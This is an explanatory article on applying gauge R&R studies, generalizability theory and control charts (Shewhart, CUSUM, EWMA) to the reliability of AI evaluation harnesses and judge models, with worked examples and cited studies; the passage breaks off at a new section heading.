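General Motors developed the method in the 1960s (Wheeler, 2011, *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) took it over in 1989, and it has since spread to many other industries.

Suppose a factory makes metal shafts and checks their diameter with a hand-held gauge. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) advises collecting a random sample of parts that covers the whole range of sizes, then choosing several operators at random to measure each part several times. Ten shafts, three operators and two repeats would give 60 readings. The design is crossed, which means that every operator measures every part. Each reading is then a sum:

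reading = overall mean + part + operator + interaction + repeat error

The part term is how far this shaft differs from the average shaft, and the operator term is how high or low this person reads in general. The interaction is the effect specific to this operator measuring this shaft. For instance, an operator who squeezes thin shafts too hard reads those shafts low and the others correctly. Repeat error is the variation between readings when the same person measures the same shaft again.

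The study estimates the variance of each term, which is the square of its standard deviation, because the variances of independent sources add up. The variance of the repeat error is the repeatability. The operator and interaction variances sum to the reproducibility. Repeatability and reproducibility sum to the gauge R&R, which is the total variance from the measuring system.

### The analysis of variance

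The calculation starts from the overall mean, the mean for each part, the mean for each operator, and the mean for each cell, where a cell is one operator's repeats on one part. The table gives the formulas for r parts, s operators and t repeats, taken from OriginLab's *Algorithm for Gage R&R Study*. MS is the mean square, which is the sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Variance component |
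|---|---|---|---|
| Part | s × t × Σ(part mean − overall mean)² | r − 1 | (MS part − MS interaction) / (s × t) |
| Operator | r × t × Σ(operator mean − overall mean)² | s − 1 | (MS operator − MS interaction) / (r × t) |
| Interaction | t × Σ(cell mean − part mean − operator mean + overall mean)² | (r − 1) × (s − 1) | (MS interaction − MS repeats) / t |
| Repeats | Σ(reading − cell mean)² | r × s × (t − 1) | MS repeats |

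The subtractions are needed because each mean square also includes noise from the rows below it in the table. Even if no operator treated any part unusually, repeat error would still make the cell means differ a little. The interaction mean square therefore estimates the repeat variance plus t times the interaction variance, so subtracting the repeat variance and dividing by t gives the interaction variance.

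When a variance component is small, the subtraction can give a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. OriginLab's software and the program described in Minitab's *Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study* both report such estimates as zero. If the interaction is no larger than chance would explain, OriginLab's method drops that term and counts its variation as repeat error.

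### Three models on two harnesses

In an AI gauge study, models take the place of parts, harnesses replace operators, and reruns are the repeats. Judge models, or different laboratories running the same test, can also fill the operator role.

Suppose an evaluator runs three hypothetical models, X, Y and Z, twice on each of two harnesses, A and B. The harnesses give similar results for X and Y, but harness B cannot parse the format Z uses for many of its answers.

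| Model | Harness A | Harness B | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 59, 61 | 59, 61 | 60 |
| Y | 69, 71 | 69, 71 | 70 |
| Z | 79, 81 | 39, 41 | 60 |

The overall mean is 63.3. Harness A averages 70 and harness B averages 56.7. All 12 readings lie one point from their cell mean, so the sum of squares for repeats is 12. With six degrees of freedom, the mean square is 2.

The cell for Z on harness A has a mean of 80, so its interaction effect is 80 − 60 − 70 + 63.3 = 13.3. The effect is −13.3 for Z on harness B, and either 6.7 or −6.7 for each of the four X and Y cells. Adding the squares of these six effects and multiplying by two, the number of repeats, gives an interaction sum of squares of 1,066.7.

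| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 266.7 | 2 | 133.3 | −100, reported as 0 |
| Harness | 533.3 | 1 | 533.3 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1,066.7 | 2 | 533.3 | 265.7 |
| Repeats | 12.0 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The interaction accounts for 265.7 of the total variation of 267.7, or 99%. If there were no real interaction, a mean square this large relative to the repeats would occur in about one in 700,000 studies.

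The zero for the harness is consistent with harness B's average being 13.3 points lower, because that gap comes entirely from Z. When harnesses disagree this much about individual models, the choice of models alone will often produce a gap this large between their averages. An evaluator who tested only whether one harness scores higher on average would find no significant difference and might declare the two interchangeable.

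The zero for the models means that the data contain no difference between them that is consistent across harnesses, because harness A ranks Z first and harness B ranks it last. The models may still differ in quality.

The table also cannot identify the faulty harness. With only two harnesses, the interaction terms are equal and opposite, so the same numbers would result if harness A were giving Z credit for wrong answers. But the study narrows the search to one model, so someone can read a few of Z's transcripts and find the parsing fault quickly.

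Rerunning harness B alone would not have revealed a problem. Its paired scores for the three models are 59 and 61, 69 and 71, and 39 and 41, so it is exactly as repeatable as harness A and separates the models clearly.

### The 10% and 30% thresholds

AIAG's usual test divides the standard deviation of the measuring system by the total standard deviation. A result below 10% is acceptable, 10% to 30% may be acceptable for some uses, and above 30% is unacceptable.

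With both harnesses in the study, the result is 100%, a clear failure. When each harness is studied alone, the faulty one, B, surprisingly gets the better rating. Its variance between models is 232.3 and its repeat variance is 2, so the ratio is √(2 / 234.3), or 9.2%, which passes. For harness A, the ratio is √(2 / 101), or 14.1%, which is only marginal. Harness B rates better because its fault pushes the models' scores further apart, so the same repeat error is a smaller share of the total variation.

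Quality engineers also object that the test uses standard deviations, which do not add up as variances do. In an AIAG example that SPC for Excel's *Three Ways to Analyze a Gage RR* works through, repeatability comes to 17.6% of the total, operators to 20.0% and parts to 96.4%, which makes 134%. Squaring these ratios gives shares of the variance that add up to 100%, with 7% from the measuring system and 93% from the parts. The 7% looks far more reassuring than the official 26.7%, but the 10% and 30% limits also shrink when squared, to 1% and 9%. *Improved gage R&R measurement studies*, a critique on Purdue University's website, calls the final ratios of standard deviations the most significant error in the AIAG procedure.

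SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* recommends never using the AIAG thresholds and instead using Wheeler's system, which sorts instruments into four classes. The two systems can rate the same gauge very differently. In an example from SAS, a gauge responsible for 6.7% of the variance is "First Class" under Wheeler's system, but its AIAG ratio would be 25.9%, close to the limit for rejection.

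Harness B looks good under either system, so changing the scale would not help. The more serious weakness for AI evaluation is that any such ratio depends on which models are in the study. Adding one very weak model increases the total variation and improves every harness's rating, even though the harnesses have not changed.

It is safer to report the measurement error in points and compare it with the smallest gap that matters. JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis* describes a factory equivalent, which divides the spread of the measurements by the range of sizes the product's specification allows. In the three-model example, the repeat variance is 2, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2), or 2 points. Two models on the same harness therefore have to differ by about 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

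### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed a version of this analysis, called generalizability theory, for exams and ratings. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. If three teachers each mark the same 30 students' essays, the scores depend on the students, the essay questions and the teachers. Generalizability theory uses the same kind of analysis of variance to split the variation in scores among these sources. The students are the objects of measurement, and the conditions that vary, such as the questions and teachers, are called facets.

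Generalizability theory is named for the question it addresses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that evaluators usually want to know how a model would do across all the items and judges they might have used, rather than only on the ones they did use. A score is dependable only if it generalizes to that larger set.

An analysis has two steps. A G-study estimates the variance components from a crossed experiment, much as a gauge study does. A D-study then puts those components into a formula to predict how reliable a different design would be, for example one with twice as many questions or a second judge. For a benchmark on which judge models score the responses, the error in comparing models is

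E = V(model × question) / q + V(model × judge) / j + V(model × question × judge) / (q × j) + V(repeat) / (q × j × n)

where q is the number of questions, j is the number of judges and n is the number of repeats. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from real differences between models:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + E)

A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would be the same with other questions and judges, and 0 means the ranking contains no information about the models. By convention, 0.8 is good enough for most purposes.

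Unlike a gauge study's total, this formula has no term for a judge's general strictness. A judge that takes half a point off every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the score has to meet a fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, strictness matters and the evaluator has to add it to the error.

### How much of a score comes from the judge

It is unclear whether anyone has published a study of a language-model harness under the name gauge R&R. The closest work mostly uses generalizability theory. It usually treats judge models or prompts as the operators and holds the rest of the harness fixed.

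In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times. The same five models then judged every answer, producing 4,000 scores per model. For a single run with a single judge, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

The share is so large because averaging over 80 questions reduces every other source of error. For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance was 1.53 between questions and 0.95 between judges. Dividing the 1.53 by 80 leaves 0.02, but with a single judge the 0.95 is not reduced.

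The 94% figure combines a judge's general strictness with how it scores a particular model, because the researchers estimated the judges' offsets separately for each model. It does not mean that 94% of a ranking is noise. The researchers also published each judge's average score for each model, and applying the gauge formulas to those 25 averages separates the two effects. The formulas attribute about 40% of the variance to the models, 31% to the judges' strictness and 30% to the interaction between judge and model, which here includes a little leftover noise. These shares are rough because there were only five models and five judges.

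The interaction alone changed the winner. Three models came first depending on the judge, and Qwen tied for first when it judged itself, although the full panel ranked it last. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend rotating the judges across questions, which costs no more than using one. With five judgments per question, a randomly chosen single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rotation.

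Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran a larger experiment on safety verdicts, collecting 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges classified each response as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, repeating each combination eight times. The 50,760 judgments cost about $12.

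The interaction between response and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance. The judges agreed on the clear cases and split on a few borderline ones. The wording and the temperature each contributed less than 5%, so refining the judge's instructions would have removed little of the variance. Messing's D-study predicts that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The full experiment, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only 3% more.

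Because the objects of measurement are individual responses, the 43.9% shows how much judges disagree about which responses are safe, not how much a model's overall safety score would change with the judge. The share also depends on the statistical scale. It rose to 87% when Messing analysed the same data in log-odds, which suit yes-or-no outcomes better when one outcome is rare. The interaction was the largest component on both scales, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact share.

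### Why more questions don't help

The formula for E has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Adding questions shrinks every term that has q beneath it, but V(model × judge) is divided only by the number of judges. With one judge and unlimited questions, G can rise no higher than

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × judge))

If the model variance is 3 and the model-by-judge variance is 2, the ceiling is 0.6, whether the benchmark has 80 questions or 80,000.

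Anand (2026) measured this ceiling in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. The study covers 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each), nine judges and three repeats, for a total of about 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand included three of the judges to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. The table shows the ceiling for a single judge with and without those three. Like MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 test chat responses. Anand chose the last set of questions because they separated systems well.

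| Questions from | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 |

No benchmark reaches a reliability of 0.8 with all nine judges, but three do with only the six current ones. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also reports which judges it covers.

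The scoring method mattered as well. When Anand replaced the general 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.986, though that test had only 11 systems. It also introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

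Anand then collected 60 improvements that other researchers had reported. Their median was 0.28 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 that came from MT-Bench were smaller than 0.54, the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect with that benchmark's 80 questions. Anand's general rubric probably makes this threshold too high, so some of the 17 improvements may be real, but a single judge's scores are weak evidence for them.

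The same algebra applies to harnesses. If every run goes through one harness, no number of extra questions or reruns will reduce the model-by-harness interaction. In the three-model example, running Z on a million questions through harness B would only make the 40% estimate more precise.

### What reruns alone can show

LiveMCPBench tests whether agents can find and use the right tools from a large collection. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of the benchmark's 95 tasks with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A published score based on one run could have fallen anywhere in that range.

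If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the score's standard deviation would be 4.7 points and 23 runs would typically span about 18 points, close to the 18.9 observed. But agents usually pass some tasks nearly every time and rarely pass others, which should make the score vary less. Either this agent's results varied between runs on almost every task, or something else was adding noise.

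The grader may cause some of the variation. In every run, a judge model writes a new list of criteria for each task and then checks whether the agent met them, so identical work can face different standards. In gauge terms, the experiment by Vaghasiya and colleagues had one part, one operator and 23 repeats. They point out that it cannot separate the agent's variation from the grader's, because both changed in every run.

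Grading each stored response more than once separates variation in the grading from variation in the model's responses. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) did this for 120 expert questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It collected three sets of responses from each model, and a panel of three judge models graded each set three times.

| Model | Standard deviation between sets of responses | Standard deviation between gradings |
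|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

Shaik and colleagues conclude that extra effort should go into collecting more responses rather than regrading the same ones. Their figures support this, but they measure only the panel's repeatability. The same three judges did all the grading, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the other two. Panels of two of these judges reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of individual claims. A different panel could easily change a score by much more than 0.15 points.

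### When opposite effects cancel

Gringras's study of safety tests ran each of six models in four setups, much like a gauge study in which the scaffolds are the operators. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Judged by the 0.5% figure alone, scaffolds seem to matter little.

The results for individual models are evidence against that reading. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Those two effects average to a gain of one point. As with harness B, averaging the differences hides a large interaction.

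Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for a single safety score that combines the four benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to quite good for comparing models. Gringras argues that this uncertainty is reason enough not to base deployment decisions on the score.

Wide intervals are normal when a study has few models, because a variance estimated from six models has only five degrees of freedom. The same problem affects harnesses, since few evaluators can run more than two or three. A variance estimated from two harnesses has one degree of freedom, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times the estimate. Evaluators can use such a study to detect a large disagreement, as in the three-model example, but not to predict how far a new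 harness would differ.

A small study can still be worthwhile. Messing suggests a pilot of about 180 calls, costing less than a dollar, to find which source of variation is largest. For faults in parsing and grading, a study can use stored transcripts and treat two independently written parsers and graders as the operators.

### Faults that every operator shares

A gauge study detects disagreement between operators, so it misses any error they all make. If harness A had the same parser as harness B, both would give Z, the best model, scores of 39 and 41 and rank it last. The interaction would vanish, and the ratio would fall below AIAG's 10% threshold.

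A gauge study, under any name, does not reveal a bias that all the instruments or judges share. NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* treats bias as a separate question from repeatability and reproducibility. In the *CyclicJudge* analysis, a bias common to all five judges becomes part of the model's estimated score. Messing likewise warns that averaging over judges reduces variance but not shared bias.

Shared faults are likely in AI evaluation because two laboratories may use the same library, answer key or judge model. Judges with different names can also be closely related. In a separate test of five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Three judges from one company are therefore weaker evidence than three from different companies.

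To test the first harness's parser, the second harness therefore needs a parser written independently. To test for truncation, it needs different limits and preferably a different hosting service. If both harnesses use the same answer key, only known-answer tests or a review of the key can reveal errors in the key.

### When there is too little variation

When an AI evaluation is repeated, variation close to zero can be a symptom of a fault, such as a harness reusing cached responses. This differs from a factory, where less variation between repeats is almost always better.

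Anand's study nearly went wrong this way. The service that passed requests to the judges was caching their replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical character for character and the repeat variance was zero. Anand noticed because the log recorded each response's identifier, and the repeats shared identifiers.

It helps to work out beforehand how much the runs should vary. If a model has a 75% chance of answering each of 200 items correctly, two independent runs would get the same score about 5% of the time, and five runs would all match about once in 120,000 attempts. Matches are more common if the model always gets some items right and others wrong, but five identical scores at a normal temperature still justify checking the cache.

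Other faults produce the same pattern. A harness that receives only empty outputs will report a score of 0% in every run, and a script that records a default rating whenever the judge fails will return that rating with perfect repeatability.

A variance of zero can also be legitimate. Code that regrades stored answers should give the same result every time, so any variation there would be a fault. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues estimated zero variance between repeated answers to the same MT-Bench question for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers did differ, but their effect on the score was too small to distinguish from the judges' noise. The subtraction used to estimate the variance therefore gave a negative number, which the researchers set to zero. An evaluator needs the stored outputs as well as the variance table to tell these cases apart, since only the outputs show whether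 the model answered again.

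## Control charts: noticing when the harness has changed

A gauge study describes a harness at one point in time. If someone later updates a library, a hosting company changes its servers or a judge model gets a new version, the same test may give different results. A control chart plots a measurement from each run in time order, with limits drawn on the chart. A point outside the limits means the harness has probably changed.

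### Shewhart's limits

Walter Shewhart developed the chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. It has a centre line at the normal average, μ, and limits at

μ ± 3σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the plotted value when only chance is at work. If a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause.

When the values follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of points fall outside the limits by chance. The average run length is the average number of points until the chart signals, and it equals one divided by the chance that a single point falls outside the limits. When nothing is wrong, it is 1 / 0.0027, or about 370, so an evaluator who runs the harness every night would get about one false alarm a year from each chart.

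Setting control limits at three standard deviations is a convention. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* treats the customary false-alarm rate as arbitrary and leaves the choice to whoever has to deal with false alarms. Narrower limits catch faults sooner but lead to more wasted investigations.

Many useful measurements of a harness are rates, such as the share of responses that the parser cannot read. For a rate p among n independent responses,

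σ = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

### When a parser starts to fail

Suppose an evaluator runs the same 500 items every night. Normally 2% of the responses are unparseable and the model scores 70%. Then an update changes the layout of some answers, and the unparseable share rises to 6%. If 70% of the newly unparseable responses would otherwise have been marked correct, the score falls by 0.04 × 70%, or 2.8 points.

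| | Unparseable responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 2% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | 0.63 points | 2.05 points |
| Control limits | 0.1% to 3.9% | 63.9% to 76.1% |
| Value after the update | 6% | 67.2% |
| Size of the shift | 6.4 standard deviations | 1.4 standard deviations |
| Chance that the next run signals | about 98% | about 5.5% |
| Average number of runs until a signal | 1 | 18 |

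The chart of unparseable responses would almost certainly signal on the first night. The accuracy chart would take two and a half weeks on average, and until then every score would be almost three points too low. Accuracy responds weakly because it combines the lost answers with the model's ordinary successes and failures on hundreds of other items.

An evaluator should therefore chart the symptoms of a fault as well as the score.

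| Measurement | Examples of what could change it |
|---|---|
| Unparseable responses | A new answer layout, or a stricter parser |
| Truncated responses | A lower token limit at the hosting company |
| Duplicated responses across trials | A cache that reuses outputs |
| Errored requests | A setting that the service no longer accepts |
| Output length | A stop sequence, or a new default for reasoning |

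Output length is a crude but sensitive measure. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether two samples of text came from the same model, which can use features as simple as word count. Duplicate responses need more care, because many responses to a multiple-choice question will be the single letter C. For short answers, it is better to count repeated response identifiers, which revealed the cache in Anand's study.

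A fall can be as suspicious as a rise. In the example, a run with no unparseable responses would be below the lower limit of 0.1%. Someone may have improved the parser, or the harness may have started replacing unreadable answers with a default, as happened with Wahi's ratings of codebases.

The score still needs its own chart. If a judge model becomes stricter, its verdicts remain readable and the responses keep their usual length, so only the score changes.

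Rare events need different limits because their counts are skewed. NIST gives an example with an average of 0.8 events per sample, where the usual upper limit produces a false alarm in 0.9% of samples instead of about 0.1%. In a test of 500 items, an average of 0.8 truncated responses would be a truncation rate of 0.16%. If a rate is normally zero, as it should be for errored requests, σ is also zero and the formula is useless, but the evaluator can investigate every error instead.

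### Small, lasting shifts

A Shewhart chart tests each point separately, so it does not combine the evidence from a long series of slightly low scores. Engineers sometimes add rules to detect such patterns, for example by signalling after several consecutive points on the same side of the centre line, but these rules also produce many more false alarms.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations instead. Each measurement x is first converted to standard deviations from the centre line, y = (x − μ) / σ. The chart then keeps one sum for rises and one for falls:

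rises: C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

falls: C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

The chart signals when either sum exceeds h. Subtracting k at every step pulls both sums back towards zero while nothing is wrong. Evaluators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, typically with h = 5.

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a running average in which older results count for less:

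zᵢ = λ × xᵢ + (1 − λ) × zᵢ₋₁

Its limits are

μ ± L × σ × √( λ / (2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] )

where i is the number of runs so far, and the evaluator chooses λ and L. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces the method to a 1959 paper by Roberts. With λ = 1 it is a Shewhart chart, and with λ near zero it behaves much like a CUSUM.

In the example, accuracy fell by 1.37 standard deviations. The table shows the results both charts would give if every later run scored exactly 67.2%. The EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

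| Runs since the update | CUSUM for falls (signals above 5) | EWMA (signals below 67.99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 69.4% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 68.6% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 68.3% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 68.1% |
| 6 | 5.2 | 67.9% |

Both signal on the sixth run. Real scores vary, but the average delay is still about six runs, compared with 18 for the Shewhart chart. The next table gives average run lengths for other shifts, taken from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

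| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA charts catch small shifts about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms, and are slower only for large shifts. Factories often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side for this reason, according to the chapter.

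A CUSUM can also suggest when a change began, because the sum usually starts to climb from zero around then. This would help an evaluator work out which software update caused the change, but the estimate is rough. In one of the chapter's examples, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh of 15 readings. No reading crosses the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM signals at the twelfth. However, its sum had been above zero since the second reading, six readings before the real change.

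After a repair, an evaluator can start the sums at h/2 instead of zero to detect a failed repair sooner. This shortens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 runs to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 runs to 430.

### Limits for a fixed set of items

The formula for σ assumes that all responses have the same chance of being correct. A harness normally reuses the same items, and a model gets some of them right every time and others wrong every time. Those items add nothing to the variation between runs. If item i has probability pᵢ of a correct answer, the variance of the score is

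Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / n²

Suppose the model always answers 300 of the 500 items correctly, always fails 100 and has an even chance on the remaining 100. It still averages 70%, but the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1 point instead of 2.05. The proper limits are therefore 67% and 73%. With the parser fault lowering the average to 67.2%, over 40% of runs would fall below the lower limit, and the accuracy chart would take two or three runs to signal instead of 18.

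The formula can also make the limits too narrow. If the hosting service is slow one evening, many items may fail together, and the score then varies more than it would if items failed independently. The LiveMCPBench scores, for example, varied more between runs than the formula predicts.

The remedy for both problems is to repeat the run and measure how much the result varies. The repeats should span several days to include the hosting service's ordinary variation. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with an error of about 16% either way. If the estimate is 16% too low, the chart will give a false alarm about once in 85 runs. If it is 16% too high, false alarms will come about once in 2,000 runs, but the chart will miss more faults.

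*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) suggests setting EWMA limits by simulation or by resampling past data when the usual assumptions are doubtful. An evaluator who resamples should draw whole runs, or repeated trials of each item. Resampling the items would treat the test as a new set of questions each night and make the limits too wide again.

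### Separating a new model from a changed harness

When an evaluator switches to a new model, scores, output length and parsing failures can all change even if the harness has not. A control chart of the harness therefore needs a fixed check standard, such as the stored transcripts or pinned open-weight model described earlier.

Charting several check standards helps locate a fault. If the scores on stored transcripts change, the cause is in the parser, the grader or the aggregation. If those scores hold steady but the pinned model's results change, the cause is probably in the prompt or the inference stage. If only a hosted model's results change, the cause is probably the hosting service or the model itself.

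The baseline should stay fixed too. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine-learning researchers use the CUSUM under the name Page–Hinkley test. Quality engineers compare new results with a target or with an average from a preliminary period, whereas machine-learning versions usually compare them with the average of all results so far, including the latest. If a harness deteriorates slowly, that average falls along with the scores and hides part of the decline. However, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn from experience. A pinned model that keeps its notes from one night to the next can no longer serve as a check standard.

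*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies a check standard to judge models. Suppose a company has a judge score its chatbot's responses, and the average score falls. Either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's method mixes in a fixed set of responses that people have already scored. The chatbot cannot affect those responses, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human ones, the judge has changed.

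To decide when a gap is large enough, Li uses a betting scheme instead of a control chart. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that the judge has changed. Each new score multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap)

where λ is now the size of the bet and the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A second gambler bets on a change in the opposite direction. If the judge has not changed, neither can expect to gain, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit applies however long the monitoring continues. A Shewhart chart has no such guarantee, since it has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 runs and will eventually give one.

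Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Li also tested what the paper calls the industry default, a significance test at the 5% level repeated after every new score. That test gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

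A Page–Hinkley detector, a type of CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 8% of the time. The switch moved scores by just 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a CUSUM can still miss small shifts despite its advantage in detecting them.

The method can also miss a decline in the chatbot. When both alarms go off within a set period, it always attributes them to a change in the judge, because a changed judge makes the evidence about the chatbot unreliable. If the chatbot became worse at the same time, someone would have to find that out separately.

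### Too many charts and too few runs

Each additional chart adds false alarms. With ten independent charts, the chance of at least one false alarm per run is 1 − 0.9973¹⁰, or 2.7%, about one every 37 runs. An evaluator who charts five measurements on each of eight benchmarks would see a false alarm about every ten runs, and staff who investigate a harmless alarm every week or two may start to ignore all alarms.

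Wider limits reduce false alarms. To keep the combined false-alarm rate for ten charts at 0.27%, each needs limits at 3.64 standard deviations. In the parser example, the chart of unparseable responses would still have about a 95% chance of signalling on the next run. The accuracy chart, with its original σ, would take about 75 runs to signal instead of 18. Measurements that respond strongly to a fault are worth charting partly because they still reveal it quickly when the limits are wide.

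Many evaluations run too rarely for these methods. If a company runs a dangerous-capability test six times a year, 20 baseline runs take more than three years, and a detection delay of 18 runs adds another three. EWMA charts help a little, but even a delay of six runs would last a year. ASN's *Control charts*, which outlines a standard for them, recommends them when production is slow or testing is expensive.

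It is more practical to chart check standards that take little compute every night and run the whole benchmark only when a result is needed. Another option is to chart a single long run in batches of, say, 100 items. A sudden rise in errors halfway through would be visible even if the average for the run looked normal. The items must be in random order, or a block of hard questions could look like a fault.

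### Serving faults that evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's later postmortem described three faults in its own serving systems, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.
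- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some outputs. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler bug interfered with how Haiku 3.5 chose its next word for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident record, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September. Anthropic had been running evaluations all along, but they "simply didn't capture the degradation" (postmortem, quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason, according to an unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step need not lead to a wrong final answer.

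If accuracy drops by ten points on 16% of an evaluation's requests, the average score falls by only 1.6 points. With 500 items, a normal score of 70% and the original σ, a Shewhart chart would take about 70 runs to signal a drop of that size, and a CUSUM about 16. The share of affected requests was that high for only an hour, so the real effect on a score would usually have been smaller.

Separate charts for each type of server would have had a better chance of catching the faults. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults had different symptoms and rates on each. Averaging across all three dilutes a fault that affects only one. In a similar case from Li's experiments, the quality of a chatbot's responses fell on only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline that a pooled monitor missed.

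Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three more changes that led users to complain. The changes were in Claude Code and related products and did not affect Anthropic's model service. Evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first, but for different reasons.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium, which it considered acceptable, but it reversed the decision on 7 April. No control chart was needed to find this change, but if outside evaluators used Claude Code as a scaffold and relied on the default, their February and March scores came from different setups.

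On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An evaluation that works through its tasks without a break would never trigger the bug, so charting its results could not have revealed it, however narrow the limits. The evaluation would first have needed a task with a long pause.

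The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep responses short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. The company later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions. For changes that could make the model less capable, it also promises gradual releases with a waiting period to watch for problems. A control chart would be a natural way to decide whether any measurement has shifted during that period.

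### Unannounced changes in model services

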